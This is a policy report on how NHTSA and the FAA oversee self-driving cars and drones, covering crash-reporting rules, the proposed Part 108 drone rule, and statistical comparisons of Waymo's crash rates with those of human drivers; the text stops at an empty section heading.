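# What NHTSA and the FAA Require of Autonomous Vehicles and Drones: Safety Records, Disclosed Limits, Failure Modes and Human Override

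## How US regulators oversee self-driving vehicles and drones

Two agencies in the US Department of Transportation oversee self-driving vehicles and drones. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is responsible for the safety of motor vehicles, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for the safety of aircraft, which in US law include drones. A self-driving car does not have to pass a federal safety test before it carries anyone. If the car meets the equipment standards for ordinary cars, no federal rule in force requires the company to prove a safety record, or to keep a person ready to override the system, before putting the car on the road.

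Drones come under a different legal model, in which the FAA approves pilots, operating companies and, for some kinds of work, aircraft designs before flight. This difference predates automation. Carmakers have certified their own products since Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, while aviation law has long required government approval to fly.

### Self-certification and recalls

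NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum requirements for equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and seat belts. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the manufacturer to certify to the dealer at delivery that the vehicle complies, and to show this on a label permanently fixed to the vehicle. A company may not issue the certificate if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is false. Under this system, usually called self-certification, government inspectors do not approve a new model against the standards before it goes on sale.

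None of the standards measures how well a car drives itself. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), a proposal for a voluntary oversight program, explains that once a manufacturer has certified a vehicle, it may therefore sell the vehicle or run it on public roads without further action from the agency. The manufacturer may also add an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that can do the whole driving task on a sustained basis, as long as the addition does not take the vehicle out of compliance or pose an unreasonable risk to safety. The company makes that judgment first, and the agency reviews it later, if at all. Some standards still require hand or foot controls, but none requires anyone to sit behind them. The Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according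 to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

The 1966 Act helps explain the gap because it requires safety standards to be practicable and "stated in objective terms," so NHTSA needs a repeatable test with a clear pass mark. In January 2025 NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics for such a test of automated driving did not yet exist. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) likewise found no consensus among developers, universities and research institutes on how to assess these systems.

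NHTSA's main powers therefore apply once vehicles are in use. The agency can open an investigation after a complaint, a police report or a notice from the manufacturer, and investigations usually take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall it and pay for the remedy, which for an automated driving system can be an over-the-air software update. A Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report certain crashes to the agency. NHTSA described crash reports and follow-up investigations as "principally reactive" because they come after a problem has already caused a crash. Since the cars in a fleet share software, a fault can affect all of them at once, but a single update can also correct it across the fleet.

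NHTSA decides beforehand only when a vehicle departs from the equipment standards and its maker needs an exemption. Zoox, a robotaxi company, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals. Under NHTSA's 2026 announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, with oversight that can change as the company's technology changes. Smaller exemptions cover research and demonstrations. From 2016 to the end of 2023, NHTSA let 293 imported self-driving vehicles operate under these exemptions in 25 states.

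A company needs federal approval for a self-driving vehicle if it removes the steering wheel, but not if it keeps the wheel, even when the driving software is identical and the driver's seat is empty. The vehicle's hardware triggers the review, and most Level 4 vehicles (mainly robotaxis) have kept their conventional controls.

Federal officials say they intend to fill the gap. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) summarizes the national strategy that the Department of Transportation released in September 2026. The strategy creates no binding obligations, but it commits NHTSA to work on minimum standards for driving competence. The agency was then preparing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which is a request for public comment that comes before any proposed rule. Transport Topics reported that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finalize requirements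 before President Trump's term ends, which would be quick. The agency is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards, and if the project runs its full length, it will finish after the term ends. The rule changes that NHTSA (2026) described in its March report to Congress would adapt old standards for lights, wipers, defrosters and transmission controls to cars without drivers, but would not test how the cars drive.

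### One robotaxi trip

Regulators describe automation with a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. Strictly, a level describes a feature rather than a whole vehicle, since a car may have several features and the driver may have none of them switched on.

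The developer of a Level 4 robotaxi designs its driving system for particular streets, speeds and weather, which are called its operational design domain. Within that domain, the system steers, brakes, tracks other traffic and chooses a path, and nobody in the car has to pay attention.

Halfway through the ride, dense fog comes in, which the developer did not design the system to handle. The system slows the car, selects a place to stop and pulls over. This response to a failure, or to conditions outside the domain, is called the fallback. When the car has come to a stable stop, it has reached a minimal risk condition. A remote employee may then advise the system on how to proceed without driving the car, which is called remote assistance, or the company may send somebody to collect the car.

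The levels differ chiefly in who has to deal with the fog:

- **Level 2:** The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver supervises continuously and has to notice the fog without a prompt.
- **Level 3:** The system drives within its domain and issues a request to take over. The person in the driver's seat must be ready to respond, and, in the summary of the SAE scale in Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation*, that person determines whether and how to achieve a minimal risk condition.
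- **Level 4:** The system performs the fallback itself, as in the robotaxi.
- **Level 5:** The system has no restricted domain, so it should handle any conditions that a human driver could manage. No Level 5 vehicle is on sale.

A domain can be very narrow. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' permit for DRIVE PILOT, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz, limited the system to highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour. It excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. These limits are public because the state agency announced them. Federal rules let a company choose its own domain and decide how much of it to publish.

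A minimal risk condition reduces danger without removing it. A car that stops in a live traffic lane is stable, but another vehicle can still hit it. A higher level of automation also does not necessarily mean a safer vehicle. NHTSA noted that the definition of an automated driving system rests on "functionality rather than safety," so two Level 4 services could have very different crash rates.

### What the states control

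In many places, a robotaxi company also needs the state's permission. NHTSA regulates the vehicle and its equipment, while states license drivers, register vehicles, enforce traffic law and set rules on insurance and liability. Federal law restricts states' power to write their own vehicle safety standards. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 states with legislation on automated vehicles as of June 2025. Their laws differ, for example, on whether a company may run a commercial service and whether a backup driver must be in the car.

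California has one of the more demanding systems. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission. State, not federal, officials therefore review robotaxis before they operate in San Francisco, and they can write operating limits into the permit, as they did for Mercedes-Benz. States also handle traffic violations, but Fischer pointed out that a violation may also be evidence of a safety defect, which would bring in NHTSA.

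Congress may change this division. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The bill, which a House panel advanced in February, would set federal safety standards and preempt state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). By summer, Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* judged passage unlikely in the current session. If preemption took effect before a federal driving standard did, companies could escape state review without yet having to meet a federal standard.

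### One delivery flight

Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which contains the general rules for drones under 55 pounds, focuses on the remote pilot. The pilot must pass a knowledge test, hold an FAA certificate and check that the drone is in a safe condition before flight. The FAA does not ordinarily have to approve the drone's design.

Part 107 also requires visual line of sight. The pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, must be able to see the drone unaided (glasses are fine, binoculars are not) well enough to know where it is, which way it is heading and whether other aircraft are near. The rule relies on human eyesight to prevent collisions, and a person cannot see a drone well enough to do that from four miles away.

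An operator can ask the FAA to waive the line-of-sight rule, and the agency may agree if the applicant shows that the flight will be safe under stated conditions. A utility might get such a waiver to inspect its power lines. A contractor paid to make a pharmacy's deliveries cannot, because Part 107 bars the FAA from waiving the rule for a company that carries other people's property for pay. The contractor must instead follow the older rules for commercial aviation. The company needs an air carrier certificate, and its drone needs either a type certificate, which is the FAA's finding that a design meets airworthiness standards, or an exemption from that requirement.

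The FAA does far more of its review before a drone's first flight than NHTSA does before a vehicle reaches the road. The FAA's process is also slow, since each approval covers a particular operator or design and a competitor has to start its own application from scratch.

### Part 108

The FAA has proposed Part 108, a set of standing rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The existing Part 107 rules rely on an individual pilot who watches the drone, while Part 108 would make the operating company responsible and have its staff oversee largely automated flights. It would also let a manufacturer declare that a drone meets accepted standards, where today the company might seek a type certificate. That would bring the FAA's approach somewhat closer to the system for cars, although the agency would have to accept the declaration before the drone could fly.

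The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule is not in force. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and another 16 months to issue a final rule. The proposal was due in September 2024 but appeared on August 7, 2025 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on two contested subjects, right-of-way and the equipment aircraft use to broadcast their position. On July 10 it sent a final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews major regulations. The text was not public then (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The FAA missed the December 7, 2026 deadline for the final rule, which was still under review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

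Judging by the reopened comments, the final rule is most likely to differ from the proposal on right of way. Under the proposed rule, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to give way to a drone. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and flights over the most densely populated areas. AOPA, which represents private pilots, objects that this puts the burden on the wrong party and wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. AUVSI, the drone industry's association, wants the FAA to publish the rule at once because operators have planned around Congress's timetable. The pilots' objection is harder to set aside, because a pilot cannot reliably yield to a small drone that is difficult to see from a cockpit.

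### Four demands, two agencies

A regulator could require crash reports, stated limits, failure tests and human override for both software and vehicles. A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many steps in computer systems with little human direction. It might book travel or repair a company's code without a person approving each step. Neither NHTSA nor the FAA has general authority over software agents.

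The table below covers the ordinary cases, which are self-driving cars that meet existing equipment standards and small drones flown under Part 107. "Proposed" marks what Part 108 would add. The table leaves out exempted cars and type-certified drones, which must meet further conditions set by the agencies.

| Demand | NHTSA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Report certain crashes or accidents | in force | in force |
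| Maker states operating limits | voluntary | proposed |
| Maker tests defined failures | absent | proposed |
| Keep a human override | absent | in force |

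## What crashes and accidents must be reported

Crash reporting is the only one of the four demands in force at both agencies. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, while the FAA's Part 107 requires the drone's remote pilot to report accidents. The vehicle rules are much more detailed. In 2026, companies, states and consumer advocates disagreed over whether NHTSA required too much reporting or too little.

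Before the order, NHTSA depended heavily on "early warning" reports, which some manufacturers file each quarter. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, these reports do not identify vehicles with driving automation, and they cover a death only if somebody has made a claim or alleged a defect. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and is set to run until April 2028.

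### Who reports, and what counts as a crash

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, counted 106. They include carmakers such as Ford and Honda, suppliers such as Bosch and Nvidia, and developers such as Aurora and Nuro. Companies that operate automated vehicles have the same reporting duty as those that build them, but private owners and dealers have none. If several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

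A named company must report a crash if it happened on a publicly accessible US road, the driving system was on at the time or shortly before, and the company has learned of the crash. A "crash" is any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if a robotaxi brakes sharply and two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi was involved if its braking contributed to the collision or if somebody alleges that it did.

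The system counts as engaged if it was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch it on during that time also counts. So a manufacturer must still report a crash if the driver took over, or the system handed back control, ten seconds before impact. NHTSA chose a long window because a handover takes time and drivers can be wrong about whether the automation is on.

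The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice," which may be weeks after the crash. Notice means information from any source, including the vehicle's own data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even if it disputes the information or has not checked it.

### Deadlines, updates and penalties

The order requires broader reporting for automated driving systems than for Level 2 driver assistance because an automated system does all the driving. The deadlines below apply when the other conditions are met.

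| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to a hospital for treatment, air bag deployment, or a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user | five days | five days |
| Tow-away of any vehicle | five days | no report |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | monthly | no report |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | monthly | no report |
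| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the automated one | no report | no report |

The five days are calendar days, with no extension for weekends or holidays. Vulnerable road users include pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The consequence can occur in any vehicle in the crash, so an air bag that opens in the other driver's car is enough to require a report. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the month after the company receives notice.

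After a five-day report, the company must send an update if it learns something materially new about certain items, such as the severity of an injury or whether the system was on. The update is due on the 15th of the following month. The company does not have to look for more details, and the order does not require updates to monthly reports.

A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA may also refer the company to the Department of Justice. NHTSA has penalized incomplete reporting, most prominently after Cruise, a robotaxi company, left important facts out of its reports on a 2023 crash.

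NHTSA treats most of the form as public, but a company may claim that any of three answers contains confidential business information:

- the name or version of the automation
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain
- the narrative description of the crash

A company that claims confidentiality must support the claim in a separate request and, in the narrative, bracket the words it wants to withhold. The material stays out of the public files while NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid. The agency still receives the full answers, but an outside researcher may be unable to tell whether a crash happened in conditions the system was designed to handle.

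The 2025 amendment reduced several reporting duties. The previous version, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), gave companies one day to report a death, a hospital-treated injury or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and ten days to update the report. It also required them to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor, and to file a monthly report even if nothing had happened.

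NHTSA said it dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, the agency often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted it directly after a serious crash anyway. It said it narrowed the range of crashes that companies must report so it could concentrate on the kinds of reports that had most informed its safety reviews.

### Four cases

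If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car and causes $400 of damage, the operator must file a monthly report because the robotaxi struck another vehicle, even though the damage is below the $1,000 threshold. If a human driver backs into a stationary robotaxi and causes the same damage, nobody has to report it.

Suppose a robotaxi and a van collide at an intersection. Nobody is hurt, but the robotaxi needs a tow. The operator must report the crash within five days of learning about it, and would have to do the same if only the van needed a tow. A robotaxi that breaks down and needs a tow without hitting anything has not had a crash, so no report is due.

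In the third case, a car hits a guardrail while its driver is using Level 2 assistance. The car cannot be driven, but the air bags do not open and nobody goes to the hospital. Before June 16, 2025, the manufacturer would have had to report this crash within five days, provided it had notice. Under the current order, the manufacturer does not have to report it, even if the car is a total loss.

Finally, a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing, without hitting anyone. Because there is no physical impact, this is not a crash and does not have to be reported. This is the most serious of the four gaps, because the same error could easily kill a child the next time.

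The same reporting gap covers other dangerous behavior, such as a robotaxi delaying an ambulance without touching it. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA may investigate such incidents, and a manufacturer must still report a safety defect when it finds one. But the agency has to learn of individual incidents from complaints, news coverage or voluntary disclosures by the companies.

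### How many reports there are and how to read them

By May 2026, NHTSA had reviewed thousands of reports since the order began. To estimate paperwork, the agency forecast that companies would report about 5,425 crashes involving automated driving systems and 3,704 involving Level 2 assistance in each of the next three years. It said the Level 2 figure was consistent with the number of reports arriving under the revised order.

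Nearly half of the expected reports on automated driving systems, about 2,615, are monthly reports of lesser crashes, which Level 2 manufacturers do not have to file. The forecasts therefore do not mean that automated driving systems are more dangerous. The totals also cannot be turned into crash rates, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. A company with more crashes may have driven many more miles.

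NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, also warns that manufacturers and operators do not detect crashes equally well. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets closely and usually learn of a crash at once. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some cannot send crash data to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may not hear about a crash until the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. A carmaker that receives good data from its cars can therefore appear to have a worse safety record than a competitor that receives less.

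The files can also contain several reports of one crash, because companies file updates and two companies may hold different information about it. NHTSA adds an identifier to link these reports, but the identifier can be missing or wrong. First reports often contain unverified claims. Under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes labeled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse.

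The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) used the reports to compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers, but kept only roughly one in six of the unique records it investigated. It excluded 25% of them because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. It then set aside 78% of the remaining crashes because they were milder than those people typically report to the police.

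The higher damage threshold introduced in 2025 may reduce this problem, but it also makes trends harder to interpret. If reported crashes fall after June 2025, the cause could be the narrower reporting rules rather than safer driving.

### The dispute over renewing the order

The order was due to run until 2028, but NHTSA also needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, to keep collecting the reports. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get this approval before they collect certain information from the public, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid OMB control number. OMB had last approved the collection of crash reports on March 6, 2023, for three years.

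NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, published in March 2026, asked for comments on extending a "currently approved" collection. By late May the agency was requesting "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. A lapse would not repeal the order, but it could give a company a defense if NHTSA tried to penalize it for not filing a report due during the gap.

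NHTSA received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most supported the renewal, but many of the commenters wanted changes.

Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests consumer products, objected to making the reporting duty depend on whether a manufacturer has notice of a crash. It cited two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not set up that program to transmit crash data. The company learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that is technically able to receive crash data to be required to identify and report crashes.

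NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source, not only data sent by the vehicle. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company still has no notice of a crash until some information reaches it, and a company that chooses not to collect crash data will often learn of a crash late or never.

The confidentiality rules drew complaints from several sides. Consumer Reports argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be secret. The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) said that companies often answer other questions on the form with "see narrative," so withholding the narrative hides those answers too. The public files also omit the exact date and often the precise location, which prevents state officials from matching a report to police records and checking whether companies have left crashes out.

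Virginia asked for unredacted copies of reports on crashes in the state. NHTSA said federal law bars it from giving confidential or personal information to third parties, including state governments.

State officials also want minor crashes to be reported again. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argued that a vehicle that fails to avoid someone else's mistake may have a defect in how it detects or responds to danger, and that a pattern of small collisions can be an early sign of it. The letter overstated the gap by describing the $1,000 threshold and the test of who struck whom as though a crash had to meet both, when either is enough. The gap remains for low-cost crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one. Virginia cited a 2021 study that found other drivers struck automated vehicles from behind at five times the national average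 rate, and such crashes could point to unexpected braking.

NHTSA accepted that automation can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, but said that "fender bender" reports were less likely to give it information it could act on. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. IIHS suggested a shorter form for minor crashes that might help to find defects but are too slight to compare with police records. NHTSA did not adopt this suggestion, which would have answered much of the objection about workload.

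IIHS and Virginia asked NHTSA to collect monthly mileage. Virginia limited its request to commercial operators, which own their fleets and already track the distance, and noted that California requires these figures. NHTSA answered that the order is meant to detect defects early, not to compare technologies, and that the agency can ask for mileage during an investigation.

The agency's answer is only partly convincing. Even for finding defects, it helps to know whether a company's crashes have doubled because its software got worse or because its fleet doubled. If Congress passed it, the SELF DRIVE Act would create a national repository for crash and mileage data.

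Carmakers wanted the opposite kind of change. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their trade association, asked NHTSA to:

- stop requiring reports on Level 2 systems
- drop reports of automated-vehicle crashes with less than $1,000 of damage
- shorten the engagement window from 30 seconds to five, as in the rules used in the European Union
- count the five-day deadline in business days

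The association also said that NHTSA had understated the work involved. The agency estimated two hours for each report and 19,208 hours a year across the industry, down from 31,319 under its previous approval. According to the association, manufacturers have to review every crash they hear about to find the few that qualify. Under the separate early warning rules, they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. The association has a point, since an estimate based on the number of reports filed is a poor measure of the time spent on crashes that turn out not to qualify.

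The association's case for dropping Level 2 reports is weaker. It said consumer complaints and early warning reports would still provide enough information, but NHTSA had found those sources inadequate before 2021. NHTSA also said Level 2 reports had informed many investigations.

NHTSA left the order unchanged and asked OMB to extend it for another three years. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The Alliance had argued that rules covering so much of the new-car market should go through formal rulemaking. That process would also give critics who want more disclosure another chance to ask for mileage and fewer redactions.

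### Drone accidents and near misses

Part 107 requires the remote pilot to report accidents above a certain severity to the FAA. The pilot will normally know about an accident at once, because somebody has to keep the drone in sight. Part 107 does not place the same duty on the manufacturer, although the manufacturer may be more able to notice the same fault in many drones.

Drone operators may also have to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transportation accidents independently of the FAA. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2021) that proposed changing the board's definition of a drone accident, the definition then covered events in which someone died or was seriously injured, or a drone with a maximum takeoff weight of at least 300 pounds was substantially damaged. An operator whose 50-pound drone was destroyed in an empty field did not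 have to tell the board. The board had set the weight threshold in 2010 to avoid investigating many small crashes with no significant safety issue, much as NHTSA now leaves out minor collisions.

Aviation has a channel for reporting near misses, which the Standing General Order lacks. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA, and pilots, controllers and others can use it to confidentially report mistakes and close calls. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. People may be more candid when they do not expect a report to be used against them, so the system can reveal hazards before anyone is hurt. However, because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often a hazard occurs.

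Near misses will matter more if drones begin to fly routinely beyond the operator's sight. Ryan noted that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would add reporting and record-keeping duties for drone operators, according to AviationPros' *FAA Proposes Rules for Drone BVLOS Operations*. The operating company would have to keep detailed records, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Companies that need a full operating certificate would also face closer FAA oversight and have to run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. If the FAA adopts these duties, it could get a drone fleet's safety records from the company that operates it, as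 NHTSA already does for crashes in a robotaxi fleet.

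## What mileage and flight records can prove

Federal crash reports do not include mileage, but Waymo, the largest source of self-driving miles in the US, publishes its own. Its cars have driven far enough to show that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, but not far enough to show whether they also have fewer fatal crashes.

### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

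Suppose a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same small, independent risk. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then exp(−rn). A dangerous fleet can therefore have a clean record for a while by luck. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the fleet has to drive so far that a rate of r would leave the record clean only 5% of the time:

exp(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r

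*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, argued that test driving alone could not prove a self-driving car safe before its release. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report. That would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

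The death rate has barely changed since. It was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), which makes the required distance 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million. The full-year figure is the better basis because rates tend to be lower early in the year. In 2014, for example, the quarterly rate rose from 0.99 to 1.17, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*.

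By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the required distance. But the formula n = 3/r works only for a record with no deaths. With one death, the fleet needs about 431 million miles to support the same claim, and with two, about 572 million. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths on its Safety Impact hub, a web page of crash statistics, because it considers its mileage too small. At the national rate, human driving would have led to only about three deaths over that distance.

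Measuring a death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. To estimate the rate to within 20%, a fleet needs to record about 96 deaths, since the random error in a count is roughly its square root. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the fleet should be so small. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years.

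The arithmetic is right, but a company rarely has 100,000 cars on the road before it starts selling them or carrying passengers, so the arithmetic doesn't show that testing before release can prove safety. Waymo built up most of its record while running a public service, which self-certification allows.

### Why injury crashes give an earlier answer

Since n = 3/r, the required distance is a hundredth as long for an outcome that happens a hundred times as often. The table applies the formula to the national death rate for 2025 and to the human crash rates that Waymo uses as benchmarks in its five cities.

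| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without a single case |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which any air bag opens | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

No large fleet avoids every injury crash, so researchers compare the number that happened with the number expected from human drivers. A large difference can be detected in fewer miles than a small one, as Waymo explained in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). The company judged that 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, which are much more frequent than severe ones.

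Short records can sound more impressive than they are. In July 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" is Tesla's own word and does not match any category in NHTSA's crash reports. Even if it meant no injuries, the record would rule out only rates above 7.9 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark in Austin, where Tesla has operated robotaxis, is 3.25 per million miles. Average human drivers would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles there without an injury crash, and a better than 99% chance of doing so without a death.

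### Waymo's record against human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the main peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's crash rates for 11 types of crash with human benchmarks built from police crash records and state mileage data. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, its vehicles had 92% fewer injury crashes per mile involving pedestrians than human drivers, 82% fewer involving cyclists, 82% fewer involving motorcyclists, and 96% fewer at intersections.

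Waymo has since extended the comparison using the same basic methods. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
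|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Air bag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

These intervals reflect chance variation but not errors in the human benchmark. The first row is the least certain. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it obtains a police report confirming the injury, and until then it marks the case as unknown. If two more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

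The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

For evidence about deaths, Waymo relies partly on simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but they can't reveal fatal errors that human drivers don't make.

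### Independent checks and insurance claims

The best outside check comes from IIHS, which insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

Waymo vehicles had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was about 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of about 4.1. The 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 60% to 76%, which accounts only for chance variation in the small number of Waymo crashes. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent for Waymo, close to the company's own figure.

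The results by city were less consistent. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the human rate for the four cities together, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would change the result by over 40 percentage points. Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin by June 2026 and reported 84% fewer injury crashes.

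Virginia raised the concern with NHTSA that automated cars brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues also found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, and that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did.

Insurance claims differ from crash counts because they depend on who is liable. If another driver hits a Waymo robotaxi at a red light, Waymo's statistics include the crash, but it usually leads to no claim against Waymo. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles. The study's baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving, according to *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles* (Musselwhite, 2024).

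Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars in the study (Waymo, 2024). The property figure is based on only nine claims, so the 95% interval for the 88% reduction is roughly 77% to 95%, but even the low end is a large improvement.

### What other companies' data can show

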